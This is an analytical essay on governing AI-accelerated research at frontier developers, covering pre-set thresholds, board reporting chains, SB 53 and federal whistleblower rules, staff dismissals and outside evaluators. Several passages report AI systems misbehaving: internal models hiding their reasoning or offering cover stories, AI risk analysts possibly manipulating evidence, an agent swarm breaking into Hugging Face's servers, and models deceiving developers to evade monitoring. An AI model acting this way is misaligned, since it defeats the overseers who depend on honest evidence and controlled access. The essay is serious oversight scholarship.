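A developer could set a numerical threshold in advance. For instance, Anthropic could announce that once Claude leads half of its research tasks, staff will stop using new models for capability work until a review is complete. An AI researcher in a survey that Bodkin and colleagues cite objected that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger people fear. That is a good argument against basing a long shutdown on one crude figure, but a much weaker argument against using the figure to trigger a review. Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter duties attached, may be sensible.

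Thresholds set in advance are of little use if the developer can revise them as it gets close to them. But banning revisions would have blocked the April clarification, which improved the policy. A developer could instead publish its result under both the old and the new wording for a year after each change. If Anthropic had done this, readers would have seen how far the April and July revisions moved it from its threshold.

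Automatic logs make it harder to choose convenient evidence afterwards, but logging has to start before models are near the threshold. Anthropic plans comprehensive logging for models that reach the threshold, although the same logs would help it decide whether a model has reached it. The logs should record actions, such as commands, changed files and training jobs, rather than depend on a model's written reasoning. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or offer a cover story. Neither the researchers nor their agents should be able to edit the logs. Anthropic warns that AI systems that do much of the risk analysis might manipulate the evidence.

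At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate, propose changes to the policy and approve the public report. The officer also interprets the policy. The chief executive is responsible for the company's research and revenue as well. American banking regulators have long expected banks to have their financial models checked by people who didn't build them, though Bodkin and colleagues note that the 2026 revision of that guidance leaves out generative AI. An AI developer could likewise give the decision on its threshold to an officer who has the power to suspend internal use and whose pay and promotion don't depend on the next model. The officer's independence would still depend on the chief executive unless the board had to consent to the officer's dismissal.

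## Boards that depend on management for information

A board can protect a safety officer from dismissal only if it can tell when the officer is right. Directors appoint and can remove the chief executive, but most directors have other jobs, meet a few times a year and learn about the company mainly from the executives they supervise.

If AI doubled the speed of a developer's research, the researchers would notice first, perhaps because experiments that used to take two weeks took one. The news would pass through several people before it reached the directors, and each could understate the speedup without lying.

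| Person | What they know | How they could filter it |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | How much of their own work AI agents now do | Tell nobody, because the whole team already knows |
| Team lead | What the team produces | Credit the people, or wait a quarter to see whether the gain lasts |
| Research executive | Every team's estimate | Choose the method and the baseline |
| Chief executive and safety officer | The estimate and what it would trigger | Decide that it falls below the threshold |
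| Author of the board paper | The approved conclusion | Leave out the range and the doubts |
| Committee chair | The paper and a crowded agenda | Put the item last, or keep it from the full board |

Suppose the researchers' estimates of AI acceleration run from 1.7x to 2.6x. An executive picks a method that gives 1.9x, and the board paper states that acceleration remains below the threshold. The choice of method is defensible, but the directors never learn that there was a choice to make. A lawyer may well have preferred to leave out the range, because Delaware lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect board minutes, and a range that straddles the threshold would look bad in a lawsuit.

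Unwelcome news can get lost in a long chain even when everyone in it is fairly honest. If each of the six people passes it on nine times out of ten, it reaches the full board only 53% of the time ($0.9^6$). This assumes they decide independently, but people learn from their superiors what news is welcome, so the true rate depends heavily on the person at the top.

### Why a chief executive might tell a strict board less

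Boards both advise and monitor chief executives. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models how this dual role affects what a chief executive tells the board. A chief executive who shares information gets better advice, but the better-informed board also monitors more intensively. Independent directors monitor more strictly, so the chief executive may tell them less, and shareholders can be better off with a board that is friendly to management.

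In a made-up example, suppose the board's advice is worth 10 to the chief executive, and a board intervention, such as a halt to internal use of a new model, would be a loss of 40 for them. A friendly board intervenes 5% of the time when it knows little and 20% when it knows the facts. Telling it the facts adds 15% of 40, or 6, to the chief executive's expected loss, which is less than the advice is worth, so the chief executive tells it. A strict board intervenes 10% of the time when it knows little and 60% when it knows the facts. Telling it would add 20 to the expected loss, so the chief executive withholds the facts. The friendly board therefore intervenes 20% of the time, twice as often as the strict one.

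Choosing friendlier directors doesn't solve the problem when the developer gains from concealment, because telling the board also makes it more likely that a regulator eventually learns the figure. If that risk lowers the chief executive's payoff by another 10, telling even the friendly board lowers it by 16, and the chief executive tells neither board. Both kinds of board then need a source of information other than the chief executive.

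*Biased Boards* (2024), a later model, predicts friendly boards where the chief executive starts with a large information advantage and antagonistic boards where the advantage is small. Its summary suggests that long tenure is one sign of such an advantage. Founders who still run their AI companies fit the first case very well. But both models concern what is good for shareholders, and a board that is ideal for them may still leave the public badly informed.

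### Directors who learned late

Staff at the American bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank fired about 5,300 people over its sales practices between 2011 and 2016. In 2015 a board committee heard a figure of about 230. According to an investigation that the bank's independent directors commissioned and published in 2017, the board learned the full number only when the bank settled with regulators in September 2016. The investigation blamed the head of the retail bank for resisting scrutiny, and a structure in which the retail bank's risk staff answered to the business they were checking. (The directors had an interest in a finding that managers had kept them in the dark, and the press had reported the problem in 2013.)

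Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had flight-control software that could push its nose down, and two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Shareholders sued the directors, and in 2021 a Delaware judge let the central claim proceed. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, no regular discussion of it, and no channel through which employees' safety complaints reached directors. They also alleged that after the first crash the board accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe. The case settled for $237.5 million, so no trial tested the allegations.

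The two cases can't show how often management withholds bad news from directors, because both are famous failures and boards that heard bad news early rarely make headlines. Directors in these cases eventually learned of the problems through regulators, newspapers and crashes. Hidden acceleration may produce no comparable event, since a board that believed research was running at 1.5x when it was running at 3x would see only a company having a very good year.

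### OpenAI's board in 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Altman returned four days later, after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

One of them, Helen Toner, gave examples in a May 2024 podcast interview. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. The first example is the most relevant to internal deployment. The directors were bound to hear about ChatGPT because it was a public product, but if OpenAI had kept the model for its own researchers, they would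 not have learned of it from Twitter.

OpenAI disputed the implication that safety was at stake. It had hired the law firm WilmerHale, which examined more than 30,000 documents and finished in March 2024. The firm found that a breakdown in trust had led to Altman's firing, that the board had acted within its discretion, and that his conduct did not require his removal. It also found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not prompted the decision. Toner's account is compatible with most of this, since directors can lose trust in someone who keeps things from them whether or not a product is dangerous. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't check particular claims against the documents.

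OpenAI then added directors, tightened its policy on conflicts of interest and set up a hotline for whistleblowers. Altman sat on its new Safety and Security Committee until September 2024, when the company removed him and made Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, the chair. Company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations of major releases, and it can delay a release until they deal with its concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that the committee would belong to the nonprofit foundation that controls the business. They also agreed that the committee's chair could observe meetings of the business's board and receive the safety information its directors get.

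This is an improvement on 2023, when the directors' only strong option was to fire the chief executive. But the chair is entitled to what the other directors receive, so if managers leave a fact out of the board papers, the chair won't see it either. The committee's power over releases also gives it the least leverage over models that OpenAI never plans to release. Committee members who hold no shares gain nothing personally from a hidden lead, but the foundation they serve benefits. It held about 26% of the business after the restructuring, a stake worth roughly $130 billion at the time.

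### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Anthropic divided power over its board before it had a comparable crisis. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust owns a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven founders jointly own a company that holds another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on other matters. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares to the public, describes the trustees as financially disinterested. The company created the Trust because it thought ordinary corporate law pushed directors towards shareholders' financial interests. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic said it expected the trustees to leave day-to-day decisions alone and concentrate on extreme events.

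The Trust's majority on the board has been fragile. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, quotes Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that directors appointed by the Trust made up most of the board. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The vacancy left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by others, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, able to break most ties.

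The trustees' right to information is broad on paper. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised Anthropic on the Trust's design, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that trustees may ask for any information reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company may refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding an expense far out of proportion to the benefit. The expense exception could easily apply to a request to measure acceleration properly, since a good controlled trial takes weeks of researchers' time.

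A right to request information also helps trustees only if they know what to request. Before August 2026, a trustee who had not heard of the unreleased Model 2 could hardly have requested figures on how staff were using it. The company must notify the Trust in advance of certain actions, and loops gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example, but using a model in-house is not a transfer. Since April, Anthropic has also had to give the trustees regular briefings, and they approve its choice of external reviewers for risk reports. The briefings provide some of the information trustees would not know to request, although the company writes them.

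Whether a board must approve a risk report can also depend on how the company justifies its decision. According to GovAI, version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy required the board and the Trust to approve a risk report if the decision to proceed rested partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what other developers' models already pose. A report that found the risk low did not need their approval on that ground. An executive who wanted to avoid a difficult meeting would therefore have had a reason to argue that the absolute risk was low, and a low estimate of acceleration would support that argument.

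The trustees hold no equity in the company, as Anthropic (2026) stated when it appointed the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, so they have no financial reason to go along with hiding how much AI speeds up research. The directors they elect may have one, because companies often pay directors in shares. The founders have much more at stake. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. If a hidden lead eventually added 1% to the share price, each founder would gain about $200 million, or $40 million on the fifth that they have not pledged to give away.

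Managers may care more about the company's survival than about money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, with the company expecting to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A manager who believes that would see a stop order as a threat to the company's survival.

Mowshowitz also concludes that the founders, voting together with the employees, can overrule the Trust. The 2023 design already let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the Trust without its consent. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, but they must first consult the directors and the chief executive. A determined trustee can still demand a figure the company would rather not disclose, but these rules give the company ways to hold out until that trustee leaves or loses power.

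The trustees would also struggle to judge the figure they received. One of the first five trustees, Paul Christiano, was a well-known AI alignment researcher. The four serving in October 2026 were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, Bernanke, and a Harvard physicist. They could ask good questions about conflicts of interest, but they would need expert help to tell whether a reported speedup of 1.97x was really below 2x.

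### The duty of oversight

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware corporations, so their directors must attempt in good faith to set up a system that brings them information about the company's compliance with the law. Judge William Allen stated this rule in *Caremark* (1996), in which shareholders sued the directors of a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Only a sustained or systematic failure makes directors liable, and Allen called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the rule in 2006 and made clear that it also covers directors who have a reporting system but consciously ignore it.

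*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) strengthened the duty. Blue Bell had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no food-safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no minutes suggesting that anyone had told it about the reports. Blue Bell argued that it followed government rules and that managers regularly briefed directors on operations. The court held that this was not enough, because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream. It let the case go ahead, and the case settled for $60 million. By the same reasoning, control over AI research looks mission critical to a company that sells only AI, particularly after it has told investors that it crossed its own threshold for research automation.

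Directors are rarely held liable because plaintiffs must show bad faith, and a poor reporting system is not bad faith. A board that heard a quarterly item on research automation from the head of research would probably satisfy its oversight duty, however little the item revealed. Courts also distinguish breaking the law from taking business risks. In 2009, a court dismissed most of a case against Citigroup's directors over subprime mortgage losses on that basis. Fast research is lawful, but California's SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so directors who knowingly ignored signs of such statements would be ignoring a breach of the law.

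Shareholders who sue directors for failing in their oversight duty do so on the company's behalf and must show that it suffered a loss. That is hard to do if the concealment worked and made the company money. People put at risk by a hidden speedup couldn't sue under this duty, because the right belongs to shareholders. The duty still pushes boards to form committees, set schedules and keep minutes, and the resulting records can make a later concealment easier to prove.

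### Giving directors their own sources

Many large companies employ internal auditors, who check the company's controls and report to the board instead of to the managers they check. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have this function, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, does not. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes audits of the models, of the systems around them (access controls, logs, monitoring) and of governance, meaning who decides what and on what information.

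A governance audit is the cheapest kind because it consists mostly of interviews and documents, but it can miss problems in the systems themselves. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit bureau Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident policies but still failed to patch a known flaw that hackers exploited in 2017. An auditor who confirmed only that the committee met and received its paper would have approved the 1.9x figure described earlier. To learn that the researchers' estimates ran up to 2.6x, the auditor would need access to the original estimates, the staff who made them and the logs behind them.

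Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. The most sensitive material can then stay with internal staff. Auditors recruited from the research teams would understand the work best, but they might be checking controls they had recently helped design, so the company would need a cooling-off period.

Speed is a harder problem, because the usual audit cycle is a year and even the rapid review that Gomez and colleagues describe takes six to eight weeks. A rapid review that started on the first day of Claude Mythos Preview's internal use might have finished after Anthropic announced the model. Continuous auditing, in which software checks records as they arrive, fits internal deployment much better, though it costs more to build and needs people to supervise the software. The board also has to want it, since the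 board approves the audit plan that the head of audit proposes, and directors who would prefer not to know about acceleration can leave it out.

Directors could also hire their own technical staff. American law already gives the audit committees of listed companies the right to engage independent advisers at the company's expense, and a safety committee could have the same right. Three researchers and a budget of $5 million a year would cost Anthropic very little. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion by Mowshowitz's account, or about $5 million every 40 minutes. The staff could ask for every estimate behind a board paper and rerun the calculation. But they would quickly fall behind if they stopped doing research, and those who hoped to return to a research team might be reluctant to embarrass its leader.

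Direct access to logs would bypass most of the people in the reporting chain, but raw logs would be useless to directors because AI agents produce far more records than they could read. A board would do better with a short set of monthly figures taken straight from the company's systems, such as the share of computing power that research agents use and the number of experiments they launched without a person's approval. The definitions should stay the same unless the board agrees to change them. A director who saw the number of such experiments rise tenfold in a quarter wouldn't know how much AI had sped up research, but would have good reason to ask why the speedup in the board paper was still 1.9x.

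Private meetings with safety staff are the easiest remedy, but their value depends most on who attends. If management picks the staff, the board will hear from the reassuring ones, and if the board asks for volunteers, it may hear only from the most worried. The board could instead choose people at random from everyone with access to the newest model and ask them factual questions, such as which tasks AI agents did last week that people did in the spring. Staff will answer frankly only if they are protected from retaliation.

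Even an unreliable second source makes the board more likely to hear the news. In the chain of six people, news reached the full board 53% of the time. A separate route that works half the time, independently of the first, raises that to 77%. A second source also reduces what the chief executive gains by staying silent. Let $q$ be the chance that the strict board learns the truth without being told. Silence then saves the chief executive only $20(1-q)$ on average instead of 20, while the loss from missing the board's advice is still 10, so telling the board is the better choice once $q$ exceeds one half. If telling the board also brings the extra regulatory loss of 10, it is the better choice once $q$ exceeds two thirds.

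These remedies work against executives who hide acceleration from their board. They do much less when the board knows how large the acceleration is and agrees to keep it from the government. Directors might believe this secrecy is good for the company and its mission. Anthropic could reduce this risk by requiring its head of audit to send findings to the trustees and directors at the same time. The trustees own no shares, and they could replace directors who tried to suppress the findings.

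## Employees and whistleblowers

A company that hides how much AI speeds up its research depends on its staff staying silent. Employees who work with AI agents every day notice the speedup long before it appears in a report to the board, and any of them could tell a regulator.

Suppose an engineer in California works on a team that estimates AI has made its research 2.6 times as fast. The company has told the state that its acceleration is below 2x. The engineer has seen both figures and thinks the reported one is misleading.

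### What the engineer can report

Speeding up research 2.6x with AI breaks no law, and American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report violations. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that the laws covering private companies deal with specific kinds of wrongdoing, and that AI safety warnings generally don't fit these categories. Most state laws also cover only legal violations, though New York's goes further.

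An engineer can report the company's statement about its research speedup more easily than the speedup itself. SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, employees can now correct such statements, though only to the authorities. The engineer still has to link the 2.6x estimate to catastrophic risk or to the framework. That link is easy to make if the acceleration threshold is in the framework the company published to comply with SB 53, but much weaker if the threshold is only in a voluntary policy, which Anthropic keeps separate from its compliance documents.

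The legislature also narrowed the ban before passing it. According to a California Assembly analysis, the ban exempts a developer's statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that picked 1.9x from a range of 1.7x to 2.6x could use that defence. The engineer needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the company broke the law, but would have to guess how a court would view the company's choice.

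SB 53 also lets some staff report a danger when no law has been broken. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or a model escaping its developer's control. Faster research might make all of these more likely because it leaves less time for testing, but an engineer couldn't say which incident it would cause.

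An engineer at a listed company might report a misleading figure for AI's speedup of research as shareholder fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects staff who report such fraud, but the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, according to Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Two senators complained that the department was reading the law too narrowly. The engineer would also need to point to a misleading statement to investors, and a company can avoid making one by not mentioning the speedup to them.

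A simpler solution is to require developers to file every estimate of acceleration. The engineer could then report a missing estimate as a violation without having to argue about danger. A draft federal bill, the SAFE AI Act, would go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that it would let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Exceeding a limit would presumably be a reportable violation. But most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

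### Whom the law covers

SB 53 gives its broadest protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include harmful theft of a model's weights, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

LawAI thinks this definition could cover anyone who works on information security, or only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risk. An engineer who writes training code might not be covered under either reading, which is unfortunate because the people who build the next model know the most about how much AI is speeding up the work.

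Other employees can still report violations under California's older whistleblower law. Developers often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour, but contractors generally can't rely on either law because the legislature removed them from SB 53. The table compares these rules with the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Congress has been considering since 2025.

| Person | Reports a legal violation, California | Reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, California | Federal bill |
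|---|---|---|---|
| Employee responsible for critical safety incidents | Protected | Protected | Covered |
| Any other employee | Protected | Not protected | Covered |
| Contractor | Generally not protected | Not protected | Covered |
| Outside evaluator's employee | Not protected against the developer | Not protected against the developer | Not covered |

### Where a report goes

A covered employee can take a concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. According to FindLaw's text of the law, they must update the person who made the report every month and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, though they don't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. The board can therefore learn of concerns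 without relying on the chief executive.

The anonymous reporting channel may not keep a whistleblower's identity secret. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to identify the person, and that the company can probably succeed if only a small group is allowed to use the channel. Company lawyers might run the channel, and they work for the company, not the whistleblower. An employee who helped prepare the misleading figure may also fear punishment for their own part in it, unless the law offers individuals an amnesty.

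Employees can report to the government, but the attorney general has no clear mandate to act when nobody has broken the law. An official could believe the engineer's 2.6x figure and still have nothing to enforce. CalMatters adds that the public can't use records requests to see what employees send to the state's Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 also doesn't explicitly protect people who go to the press, even in an emergency, so the staff who told Axios in November about their fears over the strongest models had no clear protection under it.

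SB 53 makes it fairly easy for employees to sue over retaliation. An employee has to show only that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A court can order a temporary remedy while the case continues, and must consider the effect on other staff who might speak up. The state penalty, at most $10,000 per violation, is trivial for these companies, so the serious deterrent is the employee's lawsuit. The law offers no reward to employees who report and keep their jobs.

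### Europe and Washington

Since 2 August 2026 the European Union's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office opened an online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. The directive protects employees, contractors and relatives who might suffer retaliation. It also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. But whistleblowers must reasonably believe that someone has broken EU law, and the AI Act sets no limit on how fast a developer's research may go. An engineer with a Californian contract would also struggle to enforce the directive against an employer in San Francisco.

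The American federal bill would be more useful to that engineer because it covers any substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali and colleagues argue that courts have not read this standard as requiring a catastrophe. The requirement that the danger be specific could still be a problem for someone whose only evidence is a growth rate.

Another weakness of the bill is that it protects a report of danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond", a phrase that Gitau and colleagues call unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. A company could hold a meeting about the 2.6x estimate, change nothing, and argue that it had responded. Among violations of law, the bill covers only federal ones, so an employee who reported a breach of SB 53 would be protected only if the breach qualified as a danger.

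Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025, and PolicySoup's page of the same name still listed it in committee in July 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026), the full House had passed its version by mid-October, but the Senate had only a committee version. The amendment therefore still needed the Senate's agreement and then the House's. A separate House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, also has a section on retaliation.

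### Do rewards bring people forward?

The best-known evidence comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, in which Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Excluding cases that the companies revealed themselves, employees exposed 17%, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%.

Of the employee whistleblowers whom the researchers could name, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result.

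The researchers then compared health care with other industries. Health-care companies bill the government for much of their work, and the False Claims Act lets private people sue on the government's behalf over fraudulent bills and keep 15–30% of the money recovered. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% elsewhere. Rewards for the successful employees in the sample averaged about $47 million. Ordinary staff may also see more of the evidence in health care than in other industries, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

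Congress created a similar scheme for securities law in 2010. The SEC pays a whistleblower 10–30% of the money it collects when sanctions exceed $1 million, and by September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion. *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) compared companies that already faced whistleblower suits under state law, because state pension funds held their shares, with companies that did not. The new scheme changed less for the first group, and relative to that group, the likelihood of accounting fraud at the other companies fell by 12–22%. Nobody can observe undiscovered fraud directly, so the estimate depends on how well the study's measure captures it.

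Call, Martin and colleagues (2018) found that enforcement cases over false accounts led to larger penalties and longer prison sentences when whistleblowers were involved. Most of these cases predate the SEC's whistleblower awards, and whistleblowers may tend to report the worst frauds, so the study is stronger evidence that inside information is valuable than that rewards work.

These schemes are hard to copy for acceleration because they pay a share of a large sum, and SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. Even at the SEC's top rate, a whistleblower would get $300,000 for exposing one violation. The legislature could raise the cap, which an earlier version of the bill set at $10 million, or pay a fixed reward from public funds. Either change would bring in bad tips as well as good ones, and a small AI office would need staff to sort through them. The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips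 in its 2024 financial year, more than half of them from two people.

### OpenAI's exit terms in 2024

Contracts also limit what employees can say. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. He refused, putting at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage and released former staff from such terms. Sayidali and colleagues observe that the law had offered him little help.

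That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower protection didn't help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Two years later, an engineer who knows that a developer is hiding how much AI speeds up its research has the same problem.

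SB 53 now bars developers from using contracts to prevent protected disclosures. A confidentiality agreement can still cover everything else, which may include the engineer's 2.6x estimate.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into a swarm of OpenAI's agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July. OpenAI had let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the attack, and Korbak was their technical point of contact. Wang was a programme manager who, according to the three, coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up.

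Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. He received no details and nothing in writing, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

Balesni gave a similar account. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied ever sharing any and believed the dismissals were a pretext. Wang, by contrast, said the company's stated reason for firing her was that she had opened an executive's email. The company had once given her access to it for recruiting, and she had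 asked the IT department to remove that access, but it had not.

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, which published an article on the subject in September. They urged the company to keep its commitment to outside evaluators and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify cutting METR's access, and that remaining staff were now "afraid to speak".

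OpenAI replied that the three had committed a "breach of trust" by violating clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It told NPR that each researcher had violated policies more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo that the company released, a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. METR declined to comment.

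Outsiders can't settle this on the public evidence. Companies have to protect their secrets, even from friendly evaluators, and an employer may have good reasons not to publish details of misconduct. But OpenAI has not disclosed any specific violation, and the people who could best judge the chilling effect are the ones it might discourage from speaking.

SB 53 might not protect an employee dismissed for being too frank with METR. Korbak and Balesni were probably covered employees, but METR is not a government authority, a manager or a colleague, so disclosures to it aren't protected. An employee who had also raised a qualifying concern internally could sue on that basis.

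Evaluators could be misled about how much AI speeds up research even if no one lies. An evaluator who asks how much work agents did last month relies on staff to mention any log that doesn't match the official figure. Employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs may answer only the question they were asked.

### Speaking together

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Signing with so many colleagues is much safer than complaining alone, because a company that punished one signer would have to explain why it had spared the rest, and it could hardly dismiss them all while competing with its rivals for staff.

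The letter helped to make pacing a mainstream position. By September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI were both calling for some form of slowdown. But signers can safely share only their opinions, not their employers' confidential figures. A regulator could learn from the letter that many insiders worry about automated research and still not know whether AI has made research at any particular company 1.5 or 3 times as fast.

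### Shares that rise with acceleration

AI companies pay staff partly in shares that vest, or are earned, over several years. Employees who leave usually lose their unvested shares. An engineer with 40,000 unvested Anthropic shares would have had about $4 million at stake at the 30 November price.

Suppose the engineer thinks that reporting a misleading figure carries a 50% chance of losing the job. The expected loss is $2 million, before counting salary or reputation. If there is a one-in-four chance that the report leads to a fine, and the reward is 20% of the fine, then the fine $F$ has to satisfy

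$$0.25 \times 0.2 \times F \ge \$2\text{ million}, \quad\text{so}\quad F \ge \$40\text{ million}$$

If faster research doubles the share price, the required fine doubles too. The federal bill would help by reinstating successful plaintiffs with double back pay, but Gitau and colleagues warn that courts have not settled whether unvested shares count. They also note that the bill would not stop an employer from retaliating through an employee's immigration status, which matters in an industry that hires many people on visas.

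Companies that misreport their accounts seem to use stock options to keep employees quiet. *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) found that such companies granted ordinary staff more stock options while they were misreporting than comparable companies did. The misreporting companies that granted more options were also more likely to avoid whistleblower allegations. The study did not observe motives, and AI companies have an innocent reason to grant shares because they compete for scarce researchers.

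A rising share price may discourage newer employees from speaking out, because they have more to lose if they are dismissed. It may also make long-serving employees more willing to speak out, since someone who has already sold $20 million of vested shares can afford to lose a job. Companies could reduce the pressure to stay silent by letting dismissed employees keep vesting until a court or arbitrator decides whether the dismissal was retaliation.

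### Fewer people who know

As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will have the evidence to contradict an official figure. Suppose $n$ employees know the true figure, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is

$$p = 1 - 0.99^{n}$$

If staff reports are the overseer's only way to discover concealment, the probability $p$ that staff report it is also the probability of detection, and the penalty needed to deter a $100 million gain is $100 million divided by $p$.

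| Employees who know | Chance that at least one reports | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87% | $115 million |
| 20 | 18% | $550 million |
| 5 | 5% | $2 billion |

The true decline is probably steeper. People in a group of five know the company will suspect each of them, so they will be less willing to report, even anonymously. Those who remain are also likely to be senior, with the most shares to lose and the closest ties to management. But colleagues influence one another, so even a large group could stay silent if its members all believe that speaking out is disloyal.

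The AI agents that replace researchers will leave records, but the developer controls those records and trains the agents. Ordinary staff would still notice that new models were arriving sooner, though they might not know how much of the speedup came from AI.

Developers could set a minimum number of people who must have access to the evidence, so that the group doesn't shrink below that size. Anthropic's rule that at least 200 employees must be able to read its unredacted risk reports is a good start. The rule would do more if those employees could also see the estimates that management left out of the reports.

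## Outside evaluators and auditors with inside access

Employees who tell outsiders how fast their company's research is going take a personal risk. An outside evaluator can ask about it openly, because the company has invited it in, and can publish what it learns within limits the company usually sets. METR made the fullest attempt so far, at Anthropic, and published its findings on 5 November 2026.

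### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's earlier reviews mostly judged arguments that Anthropic had written. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its own report. METR said afterwards that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

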